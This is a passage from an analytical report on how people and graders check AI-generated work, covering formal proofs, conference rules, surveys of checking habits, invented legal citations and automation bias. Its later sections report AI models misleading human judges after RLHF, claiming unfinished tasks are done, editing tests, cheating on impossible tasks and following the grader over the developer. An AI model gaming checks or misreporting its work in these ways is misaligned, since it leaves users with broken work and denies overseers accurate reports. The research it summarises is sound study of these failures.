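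Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof follows a different argument from its written proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem by itself, but anyone who wants to learn from the written argument, or reuse part of it, can't assume that Lean has checked it. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This result concerns handling every possible text, and it doesn't stop a mathematician from confirming a particular statement.

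Human understanding of a proof is another separate target property. In August a researcher at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge, announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", which settled a question from 1947. In *Transformation*, Kakaes quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, who called the nearly 100-page paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". A formal proof has since made mathematicians confident of the result, but Abouzaid says the work of digesting the argument has only begun. An expert on a different problem, which OpenAI's models solved, similarly writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean proof gives him no understanding.

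DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, think this defeats the purpose. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and they now call OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". They are right that a formal proof explains nothing to a reader who can't follow it, and that human attention is limited. But a proof checker saves attention because experts no longer have to look for errors in the steps. The social process of reading and criticism also produces mistakes. An influential 1996 paper asserted that the six-sphere could have no complex structure, and Kakaes suggests that this discouraged people from looking for one.

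OpenAI has partly accepted the criticism. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts for the company's next release as "a form of raw research data" and reports that the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

### Papers whose authors may not understand them

A correct paper used to be good evidence that its author understood the proof, because the author had to find it. AI has weakened that evidence. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the leading theoretical computer science conference STOC, explains that authors can now solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. Such authors would struggle to answer questions after a talk.

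The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027 the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600, and the public list shows 1,665. They adopted several rules as experiments:

- Each author may submit at most five papers, under her own name. STOC's *Call for Papers* adds that every listed author must be human and takes responsibility for the work.
- All submissions are public. The organisers hope this will discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.
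- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the author to be visible and to give the talk herself, though AI may help with the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

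The video tests the author's understanding, which neither Lean nor the paper can show, and it takes much less effort than an interview. Watching all 1,665 would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. But an author could learn to pass by rehearsing an explanation that an AI wrote, since reviewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. The organisers have not yet reported how well reviewers can tell a rehearsed talk from real understanding.

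### Why informal work has no equivalent

Machine proof checking comes closest to being both easy and reliable. A computer can easily repeat the check, which misses almost no errors in the proof, and a person has only a few statements and definitions left to read. Someone who clicks on a citation still has to judge almost everything themselves.

This works because mathematicians can often state exactly what they want to prove in a few lines, far fewer than the proof needs. Most other work can't be specified this way or, like the contracted code in Wentworth's example, takes as much effort to specify as to do. To check formally that the minutes of a meeting include every important decision, somebody would have to define "important" and list the decisions, which would amount to writing the minutes.

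Mathematical theorems also follow from axioms, while most claims people need to check depend on what happened in the world. Lean could confirm that a trial's average follows from its recorded measurements, but not that the nurses measured the patients' blood pressure correctly or that the researchers published every trial they ran.

If an AI translated informal work into a formal language, someone would still have to check the translation. Translation should be easiest in mathematics, where terms already have exact definitions, yet at least 14 of the 100 audited statements in *Formal Conjectures* were still unfaithful to the originals after expert review. A contract or medical guideline would contain many more undefined terms, and a reader would have to judge how the AI chose to translate each one.

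## How often people actually check

A check can catch errors only if someone does it. Someone has to run Lean before it can verify a proof, and a lawyer who could look up a cited case in two minutes may file the brief without doing so. Anyone who trusts AI work because a person approved it needs to know how often people check, how thoroughly, and how many errors they catch.

People can check often and still catch few errors. Suppose somebody checks a share f of the outputs she receives, and her checks have a miss rate of m. If she is as likely to check a wrong output as a right one, then

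share of wrong outputs that she uses = 1 − f × (1 − m)

If she checks half of the outputs with a miss rate of 60%, she uses 80% of the wrong ones. Checking every output with the same care would reduce this to 60%, while halving the miss rate but still checking only half would reduce it to 65%. In the experiment with COVID-19 guidance, for instance, participants without help looked at every translation and still accepted 49% of the bad ones.

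Most of the evidence concerns how often people check, and most of that comes from asking them.

### What people say

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports a British survey from April 2026 of 899 students and 837 workers who use AI. The researchers asked how often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by looking at original sources. Of the students, 15% answered "always" and 28% "usually", compared with 20% and 24% of the workers. 19% of the students and 25% of the workers said they rarely or never check.

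Other surveys give very different figures. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* describes a survey by the consulting firm EY of more than 15,000 people in 15 countries, which ended in February 2025. In it, 31% said they review AI-generated texts, images or translations, and 19% said they edit them. The share who review ranged from 23% in France and Sweden to 42% in South Korea. EY reported a single share of people who review, whereas King's College London offered five frequencies. Someone who checks now and then could choose "sometimes" in the British survey and still not say that she reviews AI output.

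In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who use AI, 66% said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it. That figure includes anyone who did so even once, so it could be true even if most people check most of the time.

Companies also run polls to attract attention to their products, and these show how much the answers vary. Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) comes from a marketing firm, and F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) from a company that sells security software. Both polls date from April 2026, yet the share of people who rarely or never check is three times as high in one as in the other:

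| Survey | Who answered | Highest frequencies | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| King’s College London | Students who use AI | 15% always, 28% usually | 19% |
| King’s College London | Workers who use AI | 20% always, 24% usually | 25% |
| Clear Spark Digital | US adults who use AI | 17% always | 12% |
| F-Secure | US and UK chatbot users | 30% regularly | 36% |

The shares of people who say they "always" check are close, at 15% to 20%. The surveys differ more on the other answers, and differences in wording and sample probably explain much of this. F-Secure describes its 36% as people who rarely or never check responses "that sound confident", which may be the ones people feel least need to check. Clear Spark Digital recruited its respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. People on Prolific spend a lot of time online, and nearly half of this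 group used AI every day, so they may not resemble chatbot users in general.

None of these questions measures what people do when they check. In the Clear Spark Digital poll, 72% of AI users said they turn to Google to verify an answer, 46% look at the sources the AI cites, and 41% ask the same AI tool a follow-up question. A model that has made a mistake may well repeat it when asked again. Even a Google search may only produce another AI answer. In March 2025, 60% of Google searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why" produced an AI-generated summary, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025).

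Many people who say they don't check answers are using the weakest check available, which is whether the answer sounds right. That was the most common reply (47%) when F-Secure asked users why they stop questioning an answer. It is a check in the broad sense because it is how they decide to accept the answer, though it takes no effort. When asked what prevents them from verifying answers, users most often cited the lack of a reliable source to check against (38%), ahead of the answer already seeming good enough (34%) and a lack of time (19%). If these replies are accurate, telling people to be more careful will help less than giving them something to compare the answer with.

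People may also overstate how often they check, because most think they should. In the same poll, about 90% said checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility, though only 30% said they do it regularly.

### What people do when someone records it

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* is based on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen AI-generated search answers, 33% said they always or often click through to the sources, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never.

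Pew Research Center had 900 American adults install an app that recorded the web pages they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Even if the 33% who say they always or often click did so for only half the summaries they saw, and everyone else never clicked, the overall rate would be about 16%. The recorded rate is only 9%, even after adding the 8% of visits in which people clicked an ordinary search result. The samples differ, since the United States was only one of the six countries surveyed, and people who search a lot may click less than others. But a difference this large suggests that people greatly overestimate how often they click. The Reuters Institute warns that some respondents' behaviour may differ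 from their answers.

However, the 1% is not the share of answers that people check. People may open a source only to read more, or may search again instead of clicking when they doubt a summary. Pew Research Center recorded only the next page each person visited, so it missed anyone who came back to a source later. It also counted only the first three links in each summary, and it identified which searches had summaries by repeating them in April, when the results may have changed. Many questions, such as when a shop closes, hardly need checking.

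People clicked on ordinary results in 15% of visits when there was no summary, nearly twice as often as when there was one. Some of that difference must come from the kinds of search. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a website wants to go there, and will click the link regardless of what else is on the page. Still, the result matters more as more people read summaries. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, six in ten American adults said they read them.

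Chat logs show whether users express doubts in the conversation itself. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) had a language model classify what users did in 9,830 conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced a document, a program or other finished work. In those conversations, users gave more detailed instructions than in the others, but they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

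One explanation is that finished-looking work discourages questions. Anthropic also gives two others. Facts may matter less in such tasks, for example when the user wants a page layout, or users may check the work outside the chat by testing the program or showing the draft to a colleague. The logs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. They also can't be used to calculate a general rate of checking, because the sample included only conversations with several exchanges and so left out everyone who accepted the first answer and stopped there.

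Some coding agents ask for permission before they act, which leaves a clearer record. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these requests. Careful users would approve that many if about 93% of the proposed actions were fine, but users who had stopped reading the requests would approve roughly as many. To tell which is happening, someone would have to insert harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

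Experienced users are less likely to approve each step. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether interrupting catches more errors than approving each step depends on how visible the errors are. A user is more likely to notice an agent deleting the wrong folder than writing a function with a rare fault.

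In studies of health care, clinicians rejected or changed most of what AI drafted for them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York who received AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in real-world trials used the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before sending. But a clinician may discard a draft because she can answer faster herself, and, as with edits to scribe notes, a change in wording doesn't show that she checked for factual errors.

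### Invented citations in court

Court filings provide the clearest cases of people skipping a quick, reliable check. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Searching a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions did not exist, but one of the lawyers had instead asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it said they were. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" and penalised both lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

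Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects such cases from around the world in his database *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported a total of 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

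Most of these cases involve people who represent themselves and may not know how to look up a decision. But many involve lawyers, who can look one up and have a professional duty to do so. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 concerned people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

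These numbers prove that trained people with a lot to lose sometimes skip an easy check. They can't establish how often, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. A case gets into the database only if all of the following happen:

- somebody uses AI to prepare a filing;
- the AI invents something;
- nobody on that side notices before filing;
- the other side or the court notices;
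- the court deals with it in a written decision.

Only one of these steps depends on whether people check their own work, so the count can rise or fall while their habits stay the same. In 2026 the quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin told Robert he attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, because lawyers' use of AI has not fallen. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

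Part of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole database and count cases by decision date, the other 944 cases date from before 2026. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he would have added over 200 older decisions since then, and the latest quarters would have the most cases still missing.

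Charlotin himself concludes that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered", and he is right relative to the millions of documents that lawyers file. But opponents can expose an invented decision more easily than any other kind of AI error. If a brief cites a real decision that doesn't support the argument, the opponent has to read the decision to find out, and the court may never mention the error.

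### Physicians and planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how many errors physicians would catch in drafted replies to patients. Twenty practising primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages in a simulated record system. Each message came with a drafted reply that the physician could send, edit or replace, and the researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts.

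For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) missed it. Only one physician addressed all four. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

About 70% of the faulty drafts went out with the error and about 40% went out unchanged, so physicians must have edited roughly 30% without removing the error. They edited about 60% of the faulty drafts in total. About half of the edited drafts therefore still contained the error, so an edit was not reliable evidence of a successful check.

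With only 20 physicians, these rates are rough. The physicians didn't know the patients and could not harm anyone, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and the physicians had no other duties to interrupt them, which may have helped them catch more. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more. The study is good evidence that physicians can miss most of the errors in drafts they are responsible for, but it doesn't give a precise rate for ordinary practice.

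No study mentioned here follows the same people through ordinary work and measures how often they check, how carefully, and how many errors they catch. Multiplying how often people check in one study by the share of errors caught in another would not give a reliable estimate, because the people, tasks and errors are all different.

### Why attention falls

Psychologists began studying this problem in aviation, long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system and neglect other evidence. It leads to two kinds of mistake: people fail to act because the system gave no warning, or they follow its recommendation even though other information shows it is wrong.

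*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that announced when a gauge needed attention. The gauges were always accurate, and the aid was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

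Students with the aid did much worse on the events it missed than people who had never had one, even though they could see the gauges without any effort. Following an aid that is nearly always right is reasonable, but this one seems to have replaced the students' own monitoring, which its designers meant it to supplement. For the same reason, a user who would have noticed a missing paragraph in her own report may overlook it in one an AI drafted.

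Expertise only partly protects people from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists of every experience level chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right category 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists looked at every scan, but the suggestion affected what they saw or how far they trusted what they saw.

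Rare errors are a separate difficulty, because people tend to miss things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, people answered "no" sooner because they had learned that this was almost always correct.

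Haste explains at least some of this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer. That suggests people had often noticed the target just as they reported that there was none. Later experiments still found many misses for some kinds of target, so letting people correct their answers does not fully solve the problem. Reading a report also differs from searching a picture, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

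If it does carry over, experiments on checking AI work understate the share of errors that people miss. Half of the translations in the COVID-19 experiment were bad, as were more than a fifth of the drafts that the physicians saw. People who meet one error in a hundred outputs would probably miss a larger share. They would still be better off with the more reliable system. At the miss rates from the picture search, someone checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of the 500 errors if half were wrong, and 3 of the 10 errors if 1% were wrong. The danger is greatest when someone measures her miss rate on a poor system, or on a test full of errors, and assumes that it also applies to a more reliable system.

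Airports deal with this by projecting images of fake weapons into the scans of real luggage. Screeners then see targets more often, and their employer learns how many they miss. A company could plant errors in AI work in the same way, as long as someone keeps a list of them and removes any that reviewers miss.

The surveys fit this account only loosely. In the Clear Spark Digital poll, 14% of daily users always verify, compared with 17% of all users. F-Secure found that 41% of people who use chatbots for many kinds of task rarely or never check, compared with 26% of those who use them for a few. Familiarity may make people less careful, but F-Secure points out that people who were never careful may also be more likely to start using chatbots for many kinds of task.

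### When skipping a check makes sense

So far, every skipped check has looked like a failing. But checking takes time, and sometimes the errors it would prevent cost less than that time. The benefit of a check is

value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, 5% of outputs are wrong, and each error that gets through takes 300 minutes to fix. A perfect check saves 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes on average, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes. A check that catches only 40% of the errors saves 6 minutes on average, so the user loses 4 minutes each time she does it. The check has to catch two thirds of the errors to break even.

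Over 100 outputs, the totals are as follows. The last row adds a two-minute skim that catches one error in five:

| Policy | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Perfect 10-minute check | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10-minute check that catches 40% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 2-minute skim that catches 20% | 200 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

The skim is worth doing although it misses most of the errors, because it is so cheap. The 10-minute check that catches 40% is the worst choice, even though it catches twice as many errors as the skim. A person who knew these figures would either pay for the good check or settle for the skim. (The calculation is slightly generous to checking. It leaves out false alarms and the time needed to fix an error once someone has found it.)

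Checking less becomes reasonable as models improve. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, a perfect check is worth only 3 minutes of a user's time, so the user is right to skip a check that takes 10. Falling rates of checking therefore don't prove that users are growing careless. That conclusion also requires evidence that errors were still frequent or serious enough to justify the effort of checking.

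However, an average loss may not show whether a check catches the errors that waste the most time. Suppose that 98% of errors waste 10 minutes each and the other 2% waste 14,510 minutes each, about 30 working days, so the average is still 300 minutes. A check that catches all of the small errors and none of the large ones has a miss rate of only 2%, but it saves about half a minute per output (0.05 × 0.98 × 10). A check that catches only the large errors would save about 14.5 minutes. When a task only seems easy to check, users are likely to have the first kind of check and believe they have the second.

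The person who decides whether to check may also not be the one who bears the loss. If 100 of the 300 minutes fall on the user and 200 on other people, a perfect check is worth 5 minutes to her and 15 to everyone together. She will skip it, which is the right choice from her own point of view. Those other people include doctors' patients, lawyers' clients, and the judges who, according to Bloomberg Government, complain that invented citations distract them from the merits of their cases.

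Courts try to correct this with penalties. In the American cases involving lawyers where Vaquill found a monetary penalty, the median was $3,000. Suppose that looking up 20 citations takes a lawyer an hour that she could bill at $300. If that penalty were her only concern, checking would be worth the hour only if she had more than a 10% chance of being fined for not checking. The risk of suspension and the harm to her reputation make the real threshold much lower, but a lawyer who believes that her AI tool almost never invents cases could still decide not to check.

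Such beliefs are the weak point in the case for skipping checks, because people estimate the error rate from the errors they notice. The user whose check catches 40% of errors finds only two of the five errors in 100 outputs. If she thinks her check is thorough, she concludes that 2% of outputs are wrong. A perfect check would then seem to be worth only 6 minutes, so she stops doing her own, which takes 10. She then finds even fewer errors, and her estimate falls further.

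A random audit would correct the estimate. If a thorough check takes an hour and she does it for one output in 20, auditing adds an average of 3 minutes per output. But if 5% of outputs contain errors, she would need about 60 checks, spread over 1,200 outputs, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That could take one person a year. A company with 50 people doing similar work could pool their samples and reach 60 checks after each person had handled 24 outputs.

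## What happens when training rewards passing a weak check

When a user accepts a wrong output, the damage is usually limited to that piece of work. A wrong output that a grader accepts during training also affects what the model produces later, because training reinforces whatever the grader accepts. Errors the grader catches become rare, but those it misses earn the same reward as correct work, so they persist or become more common.

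The grader's miss rate therefore rises as the model improves, even though the grader hasn't changed. Suppose it tests the median function only on lists of odd length. A function that doesn't sort the list fails, so training makes that mistake rare. A function that returns the upper of the two middle elements passes every test, just as a correct one does, so training doesn't favor the correct one.

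For a numerical example, take a grader that always accepts 95% of right outputs. Before training, 20% of the model's outputs are wrong and the grader misses half of those. After training, only 10% are wrong, but the grader misses 90% of them. Out of 100 outputs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong but accepted | 10 | 9 |
| Right and accepted | 76 | 85.5 |
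| Right but rejected | 4 | 4.5 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 11.6% | 9.5% |

The model makes half as many errors as before, but someone who uses only the accepted outputs hardly benefits. To the developer, the improvement looks much larger, because the grader catches only a tenth as many errors as before. If she assumes that the grader still misses 50% of errors, she will calculate from the new acceptance rate of 94.5% that about 1% of all outputs are wrong, when 10% are. She has to measure the miss rate again after training, using errors from the trained model.

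In the simplest case, training only replaces rejected outputs with more of the accepted ones, in the same proportions as before. Every output from the model in the table would then be accepted, and 11.6% would be wrong. Real training can do better, since a model that practises correct methods may improve at the task in general. It can also do worse, if producing something that passes is easier to learn than producing something that works. This is most likely on tasks the model can rarely do, where most outputs that pass a weak check are wrong and training therefore mostly reinforces wrong outputs.

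The same applies when the graders are people. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and expect the errors in AI-generated research to be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also expect some errors that no human colleague would make. For instance, an AI agent might write a test for hidden objectives and name the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer looking for the usual human mistakes may not think to check file names.

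### Judges who did worse after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this mechanism on human judges. They describe their work as the first systematic study of the problem. They used two tasks for which they knew whether the model's output was correct. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

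For question answering, the researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a grader that accepted any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The grader's verdicts agreed with people's almost as well as people's agreed with each other's (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63).

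The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The results were as follows:

| Task and training | Judges' accuracy before | Accuracy after | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
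|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

According to the paper's summary, the miss rate rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points; in relative terms, the judges approved wrong outputs about 60% more often. Their overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, though the models had barely become more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

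The miss rates cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges weren't facing harder problems. They also kept trying, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

The wrong answers had become more persuasive. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it argued for one answer throughout and supported it with quotations and figures, some of them invented. One judge who accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing said the "statement and statistics" showed it was correct.

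After training, the programs were harder to read. In one case, the untrained model's program was structured clearly enough that a judge saw at once it had left out a condition. The trained model's program for the same problem was so tangled that the judge gave up following it and wrote three tests instead. The tangled program passed all three, but it passed only 32.6% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.1% for the clear one. The trained model's programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

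As a control, Wen and colleagues trained other models directly on whether the answer was correct or the program passed every test. Those models became more accurate, and the judges' miss rate rose much less. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the weak grader caused the effect, since the training method was otherwise the same.

The study has several weaknesses. The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters. Only ten people judged the programs, and the rise in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049). Judges with an hour for each program might have caught far more errors. The question-answering result has a more serious problem because, according to the paper's table of training data, the model received the question and the two answers but not the passage. If that table is complete, the model could mostly only guess, and training could improve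 little except the argument. The programming result is more relevant to ordinary use because the model had the full problem description, and people do check programs with a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own model. A method that detects deliberately planted errors can therefore fail on errors that training produces unintentionally.

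### Unfinished work that looks finished

By 2026 people were using far more capable models for much longer tasks. In April of that year, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described his experience with them in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that on large tasks they often stopped early, skipped the difficult parts and reported success. They gave long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks, and mentioned the gaps vaguely or not at all.

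In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. All the existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the model replied that it hadn't.

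On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up new computers and the script reported errors, but the model told him the job was done. He discovered the problem only when he tried to use the machines. He also saw outright cheating, at a rate well above 50% on some very hard tasks that had no clear automatic grading. He suspects the cause is training on tasks that are hard to check, where a model could earn a good score by leaving out the parts most likely to fail without saying so.

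This is one expert's experience, and Greenblatt says his use of the models is unusual. He gives them very difficult tasks and lets them work alone for long periods, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this behaviour. He also didn't count how often most of the failures occurred. His account is therefore good evidence that the behaviour exists and useful for recognising it, but it can't show how common it is.

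The few replies to the post mostly support him. One reader described similar behaviour in AI Village, a project where AI agents work in public. Agents there had marked hacking challenge tasks as complete without doing them, and had used a chess program in a tournament where they were supposed to play without help. Another reader expected automated safety research to involve a lot of cheating but also real progress.

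### Cheating on impossible tasks

AI companies measure this behaviour by giving models programming tasks that have no honest solution, for example because the tests contradict the instructions, so the right response is to report the problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite the companies' own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task 29% of the time. The two figures measure different things, so they can't show which model is more honest.

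Instructions affect how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming tasks by default and on 20% when the prompt told it not to. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%. But on impossible tasks that involved using a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%). The programming rates are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from only 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts, and small differences between models mean little.

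The definition of cheating matters even more. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that a stricter definition of deception reduced GPT-5's measured deception rate on one impossible coding task from 57% to 2.1%. A low rate may mean that a model is honest or that the definition is narrow, and readers can't tell which without seeing the definition.

Models also cheat on tasks that have a solution. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The Decoder reports that the model's estimated time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of the estimates reliable.

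Companies report much lower rates in ordinary use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI examined real programming tasks from its own employees. In about one in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, which was far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The figure covers only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring recognised, but it suggests that tests with impossible tasks are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter false reports.

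### Models that follow their grader

A model trained against a weak grader might learn a few specific tricks, or it might learn to work out what any grader rewards and produce that. The second would be worse because it would carry over to new tasks, but the two are hard to tell apart. A model that follows the grader also behaves just like one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

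In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated what the grader rewarded from what the developer wanted. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on either preference.

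Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they couldn't finish without it. The researchers ran the experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run, which aimed at ability and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
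|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could complete the task only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. The researchers also used harmless programming style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models became more likely during training to follow the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, while their preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less.

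*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the team's shorter account, includes an example without any invented documents. When a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

The closest test of a weak check's effect used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The grader checked only whether the tests passed, and both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how much each model's programming style depended on the grader's supposed preference. That preference made a difference of 86 percentage points for the model based on gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the difference was 15 points, compared with 2. The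 style tasks didn't involve editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and none of the versions was the model OpenAI released. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of programming tasks and mixed on the other two. The researchers examined and rejected the possibility that later versions had absorbed the invented documents better, which would make them respond more strongly to any new belief. That explanation also doesn't fit well with the much smaller changes in preferences that didn't involve the grader.

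### Limits of ability

A simpler explanation for much of this behaviour could be that the models can't do the work and don't detect their failures. Subtle errors would also become a larger share of the total as models improved, even without a weak grader, because better models stop making the obvious ones. A rising miss rate alone therefore doesn't show that training has selected for hidden errors.

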